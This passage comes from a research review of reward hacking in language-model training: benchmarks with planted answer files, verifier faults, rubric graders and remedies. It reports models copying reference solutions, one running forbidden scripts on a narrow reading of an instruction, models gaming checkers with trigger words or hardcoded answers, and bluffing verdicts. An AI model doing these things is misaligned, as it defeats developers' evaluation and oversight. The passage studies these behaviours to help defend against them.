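A model can also earn an undeserved pass by copying the answer. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder named `admin` to each of 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests. The operating system records every access to these files, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the model looked.

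They ran each of five models with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the model opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid any vulnerability" | "There may be an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read `admin`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
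| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The column without a warning is the weakest evidence of misconduct. Roth and colleagues say the folder's README file includes an instruction not to explore it, but the text they print only describes the files' purpose. A programmer who found such a folder might well open it. Claude Opus 5 did so in one run, then disclosed it in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. The column with the vague warning is closer to real use, because a developer can ask a model not to cheat but can't list weaknesses nobody has discovered. With that warning, between 12% and 25% of runs by four of the models still involved the planted files.

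Even a simple prohibition can be a weak specification. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin`, it ran the scripts there instead, reasoning that the instruction did not cover running them.

The rates are lower bounds, since the monitoring detects only the planted shortcuts. They also measure something different from ImpossibleBench, on which four of the same models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in a sample of 100. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four there and most on the planted files. The ImpossibleBench rates are higher than those from 2025, but they are poor evidence that newer models cheat more, because such rates depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5's varied from 92% to 1%. Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on easier problems, and suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of a complicated project. Roth and colleagues saw more on harder tasks, perhaps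 because copying a finished solution doesn't require that understanding.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

Learning to cheat on tests may also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it results from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* traced it to reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for their released models. *School of Reward Hacks* likewise reported that reward hacking on harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour.

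Inoculation prompting is a proposed remedy in which developers permit the hack during training or even ask for it. In an example from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the prompt warns the model that some training environments have loopholes, such as a test script that accepts any program that ends without an error, even one that quits before the tests have run. One version adds, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", and explains that this helps the developers find weak environments. The rationale is that a model that hacks with permission doesn't practise disobeying people. The model still learns the hack, so the developers have to remove the permission afterwards and check that the hacking stops.

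Training the model beforehand on documents written to give it suitable beliefs would be easier, but *Shallow Beliefs* found that this does not protect against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

Other researchers doubt the evidence for inoculation prompting. Riché and nielsrolf argued in February 2026 that the experiments may confuse a model that has become better behaved with one that has learned to misbehave only when the prompt looks like the one from training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misbehaviour in this way, so that it returns when the context contains the right cue. A developer who tests the repaired model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem, and would also need to try prompts that resemble the coding environments in which the model learned to cheat.

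## Training against automatic checkers that make mistakes

Most mathematics training rewards a model for matching a known final answer, rather than for passing software tests or producing a formal proof. The model writes a solution and puts its final answer in a marked place such as a box. A program extracts the answer and compares it with an answer key, and nobody checks the rest of the solution. This method takes little compute, and many researchers have assumed that models can hardly cheat it. The program sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, and the kind of mistake affects training more than its frequency does.

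### Right answers rejected, wrong reasoning accepted

If the key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that compares text will reject a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. It also reports that, in an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

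These checkers rarely accept a wrong final answer, but one setup accepts answers that are off by one when the right answer is 10,000 or more, so a model that forgets one case in a large counting problem would score 1.

A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns the same reward as a model that divides top and bottom by 16. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A developer who wants valid reasoning would call the reward for crossing out the sixes a false acceptance, but the error rates above miss it because they count only final answers. Some developers have a second model score each step of the solution instead. In one such training run, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so the scores depended partly on wording.

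A language model can also grade final answers, since it can recognise more ways of writing them than a rule-based checker can. But on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, one such grader made 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections, while a rule-based checker made no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections. Language-model graders have also approved an answer consisting of a single colon. In a training run against a vulnerable grader, 94% of the trained model's outputs eventually consisted of just the words "Thought Process:".

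### Errors that a model can learn to seek

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might reject every correct answer with the same probability. The chance of a systematic error also depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to use or avoid a format that affects the verifier's errors, but it can't learn to predict which correct answers will be rejected at random.

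Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect training under GRPO. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is a quantity they call $J$, which would be 1 for a perfect verifier. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, then

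$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

Experiments mostly agree with the formula, which predicts that these errors only slow learning. Flipping the rewards on 40% of the training questions lowers $J$ to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30%. Training budgets are also limited, so a run can end before a slowed model catches up. In code training with $J$ at 0.3, models ended at 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with no errors.

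Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these exactly, so they could add one fault at a time to a perfect verifier and still measure the true success rate. With the perfect verifier, the models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Fault added to the verifier | What the models learned | Result |
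|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer in English | One answered in Chinese; the other added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers within a certain margin | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly" and then do mostly correct arithmetic | Plateau |
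| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write Python-like code and make up its output | Collapse |

*Checking the Checkers* reports final success rates of 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault, against 85.6% without a fault. Both words earned a guaranteed reward, but the model also learned the habits that went with them. Egashira and colleagues measured this by comparing answers containing a phrase with other answers to the same problem and averaging the difference in their scores under the perfect verifier. If a phrase was common before training and went with worse answers, rewarding it led to collapse. If it went with better answers, accuracy reached a plateau. Rare phrases that went with worse answers usually faded away.

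The initial error rate didn't predict these results. When the researchers halved the accepted margin to cover only answers on one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. They had apparently learned to aim too high or too low.

### A toy example

Suppose a model's honest attempts at some task pass the verifier 40% of the time, and those that pass are correct. An exploit passes 95% of the time but is always wrong, and 1% of the model's samples start out as exploits. The odds of an exploit are then 1 to 99. A simple model of training is that the logarithm of these odds grows at the difference in average reward, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 per unit of time. If $x$ is the share of exploits,

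$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = -\ln 99 + 0.55\,t.$$

Exploits reach half of all samples when the right side is zero, at $t = \ln(99)/0.55$, or about 8.4.

| Time | Share of exploits | Average reward | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.45 | 37% |
| 8.4 | 50% | 0.68 | 20% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.88 | 5% |
| 16 | 99% | 0.94 | 1% |

A developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement, with the reward rising towards 0.95 while correctness falls towards zero.

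Real training under GRPO would start more slowly. When 1% of answers are exploits, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers contains one, and a group without an exploit can't reinforce exploiting. By Rad and colleagues' formula, with honest attempts and exploits in place of right and wrong answers, the rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time needed to reach 50%. A long period with few exploits is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

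The example also assumes that honest attempts never improve. If they passed 96% of the time before exploits became common, training would favour them instead. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this competition. In one of its tasks, a model judges a Python function. If the model calls the function correct, it always gets a reward $b$, because the reward doesn't check that verdict. If it calls the function buggy, it must name an input on which the function fails, and it gets $r$ only if the input works. With a success rate of $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns $pr$ on average, so calling the function correct earns more when $b$ is larger than $pr$. In the toy example, an honest pass would have to earn more than 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, times as much as an exploit's pass for honest attempts to earn more on average.

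No run that started with $pr$ above $b$ ended in bluffing. In four runs on logic puzzles, $pr$ started at 95% of $b$. All four moved towards bluffing but then recovered because the model got better at the honest attempts, and they ended 68–85% honest. In four control runs, the honest verdict earned a random reward with the same average as in the first four runs at the start. Improving at the honest attempts didn't raise this reward, and all four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

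Raising the reward for honest attempts also helps only up to a point. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two code models labelled about half of the correct functions buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model's success rate has risen.

### Rules that name every train

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models using an exploit that nobody had planted. Their task gives a model descriptions of some trains and says which go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions and write it as a short logic program. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good rule is

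```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

which means that a train goes east if it has a red car. A verifier that checks only whether the program sorts the given trains correctly also accepts

```
eastbound(train0).
```

This line states the answer for one train and would be useless for a new one. Some models instead wrote a line that looks like a rule but lists individual cars by name. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage models to hide the trick. The output alone can't confirm this, since the models may just have been trying to use the required format.

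Renaming every train and car and running the same program again reveals the trick. The rule about red cars still works, but the line about `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

| Model | Shortcuts, two easier levels | Shortcuts, two harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
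| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano used a shortcut in 74% of tasks. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR behave this way. Their table supports this only loosely, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models known to be trained with RLVR used no shortcuts.

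The training experiment is better evidence. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model were trained for about 500 steps. The verifier for one copy checked only the given trains, and the verifier for the other used the renamed ones. In the first run, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250, then separated, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

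Renaming closes only this loophole. A program could still pass without containing the general rule by listing the full description of every eastbound train, such as "a red car, then two short blue cars", because renaming doesn't change colours or shapes.

### When more answers pass and fewer are right

In the toy example, exploits spread because they earn more than honest attempts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that wrong answers can spread even when they earn exactly the same reward as right ones. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they call the accepted wrong answers hacks. Let $p$ now be the share of answers that pass, and $q$ the share of hacks among those. The share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Its rate of change is $(1-q)\dot p - p\dot q$, where the dots mean rates of change, so correctness falls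 when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up more of the passing answers, and the right side is the correctness gained because more answers pass. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of hacks among passing answers rises from 20% to 40%, the share of all answers that are correct falls from 40% to 36%. In this model the reward never falls, so it is rising whenever correctness falls.

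Hacks can become more common for two reasons. First, they contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. In the simplest case, with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, the hack gains on the correct answer exactly when it is already more common. Second, a neural network doesn't store each answer separately, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can also make similar hacks more likely. In small simulations, correctness improved when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers, improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

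Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model that copied it would pass. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking unusually easy, since the prompt supplied the hack and the model had already been trained on examples of it.

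They also prove that no method can guarantee detecting hacks from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and update. Suppose two developers run the same training with the same random choices. One cares only about the last two digits, so all accepted answers are correct for that developer. The other cares about the whole sequence, and most accepted answers are wrong. Their records are identical, so any program that reads only the record must give the same result for both. A monitor can do better if it also has information from outside the record about what the task requires.

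Their remedy adds such knowledge through audits, in which a person or a reliable program labels some of the accepted answers as correct or wrong. The simplest correction would push the model away from the hacks that the audits find, but it could also push it away from correct answers that resemble them. So they remove the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. If $g$ is the direction in which training raises the pass rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that makes audited hacks more likely, the correction is

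$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{g\cdot g}\,g\right),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the correction lowers the share of hacks and leaves the pass rate alone, the share of correct answers must rise by the same amount.

On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. But the theorem assumes that the audits cover all hacks the model produces and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The second assumption is often false for answer matching. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers could also be expensive. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps with 256 answers each, so near the end of such a run a developer would need up to 64 labels per step. Mistakes in the labels would weaken the correction.

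### An exact measure of the true reward

In most training, nobody can calculate the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a computer can. A language model has to explain a decision made by an access-control policy, a program that allows or blocks an action such as an AI agent's use of a tool. The model explains the decision by naming the features of the situation that led to it. The policies depend on ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can evaluate them all and find the correct features.

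The exact reward combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the model named. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model names eight, including those three. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, which gives a combined score ($F_1$) of

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times 1}{\tfrac{3}{8} + 1} \approx 0.55.$$

A common substitute tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. They are, so it gives the maximum score. This specification is weak in the same way as a sorting specification that doesn't mention the elements of the list.

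The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several faulty rewards. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on policies held out of training.

| Reward | What happened | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The explanations improved | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough? | The model named more features than it needed | 0.667 |
| Recall only | The same | 0.692 |
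| Is the decision itself right? | Nearly every answer got full marks, so 137 of 150 steps taught nothing | 0.714 |
| Exact, but unable to tell some similar features apart | No harm | 0.844 |

The reward that measures whether the features are enough ended at 0.940, although the explanations had become worse. When the verifier instead made random errors in reading which features the model had named, training improved the explanations less than it should have. Using a language model rather than a fixed program to read the explanations did no harm.

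Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of result before training, which Egashira and colleagues couldn't do from error rates. They used explanations of known quality to calculate how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. The reward that checks whether the features are enough ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. The one that checks only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Verifiers that scored too high did more damage than equally inaccurate ones that scored too low, because the model could learn what raised the score.

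The damage from the padded explanations appeared in all ten replication runs, and in seven it exceeded two standard errors. Its size varied between runs and didn't match the original estimates. The results come from small models and one kind of explanation. To repeat the audit elsewhere, a developer needs examples whose true quality is already known.

### Weak and strong graders

Medical questions have no single answer key, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader and with a strong one, on medical and science questions. They compared both graders with a panel of three leading models from different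 companies. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 76–82% of the criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited the model with satisfying. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader | Subject | Newly credited criteria that were wrong |
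|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's average error rate would not have shown this, because training concentrates on the criteria where the grader is too generous. The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion, such as advice to stop a drug and see a doctor, when the answer contained only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

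A better grader didn't fix the rubrics, though. On 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared whole answers without seeing a rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader, according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so even with a perfect grader a model can gain by adding more material, much as it could by naming more features in the access-control task.

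Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judges. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric asks for. This measure followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs. With the weak grader, it stopped improving at about the same time as those scores, while the training reward kept rising. But it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

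### Scores that rise under random rewards

In a 2025 experiment, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, a model should learn nothing from a reward that ignores the answer, because $J$ is zero. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a newer competition, the gains mostly disappeared.

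Shao and colleagues' explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far one training update can move the model, nudges the model towards habits it already has, even when rewards are random. For the Qwen model, the helpful habit is reasoning in the style of computer code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the cause is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model through which training seems to switch it from reasoning to recalling answers. But it counts every question the model got right only after training as memorised, which partly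 assumes the conclusion.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both explanations. It argues that the effect of clipping is too small to guide the model, and that random rewards mainly change how varied its answers are. It also reports gains for some models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that a strong model can benefit from this training regardless of the reward. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

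A higher benchmark score after training doesn't prove that the verifier gave useful feedback. A developer can check by repeating the run with random rewards and comparing the two trained models on problems written after the base model's training data was collected. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so many results about noisy verifiers may need that check.

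### Where the remedies fall short

Developers can look for faults in a verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzes the verifier with unusual answers to find wrong ones that pass. This can expose, for example, a code verifier that accepts printed text as evidence that a program works. Fuzzing is less useful when a rubric is missing a criterion, because the verifier then does exactly what its designers wrote.

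If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, a formula can correct the training updates for random errors. But the correction failed, even with the true error rates, in an experiment where the wrong entries in the answer key were the model's own typical mistakes. Nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

A more accurate checker often improves training less than its accuracy suggests. One specialised checker was far better than a rule-based one at judging a fixed set of answers, but improved training by only 0.8 points. After researchers trained another checker to resist phrases that had made it accept wrong answers, false acceptances in the next training runs fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a fresh search found new phrases that worked 9–31% of the time.

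Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one in some training steps. Doing this once every ten steps was enough to get models past their plateaus, though their learning was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier every second step, and a developer who could run it that often would hardly need the faulty one. In most cases the models still produced the trigger word, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

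According to *Checking the Checkers*, only seven studies have tested a defence against learnable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has yet worked against random, learnable and other systematic errors at once. A verifier's error rate can also change as the model improves. In one study, a grader without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

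Some developers have no answer key and reward whatever answer the model gives most often. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers seldom matched each other and so mostly scored 0. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Formal proof can supply the missing outside check. In one experiment, a system translated the majority answer into a Lean statement and gave a reward only if it could prove that statement. Three models trained this way did about as well as when trained with a true answer key. One of them averaged 35.40 with the proof check and 35.56 with the answer key. But an AI system writes the Lean statements, so they can be wrong, like some of those in the Lean problem sets. About 15% of the answers that passed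 the check were incorrect.
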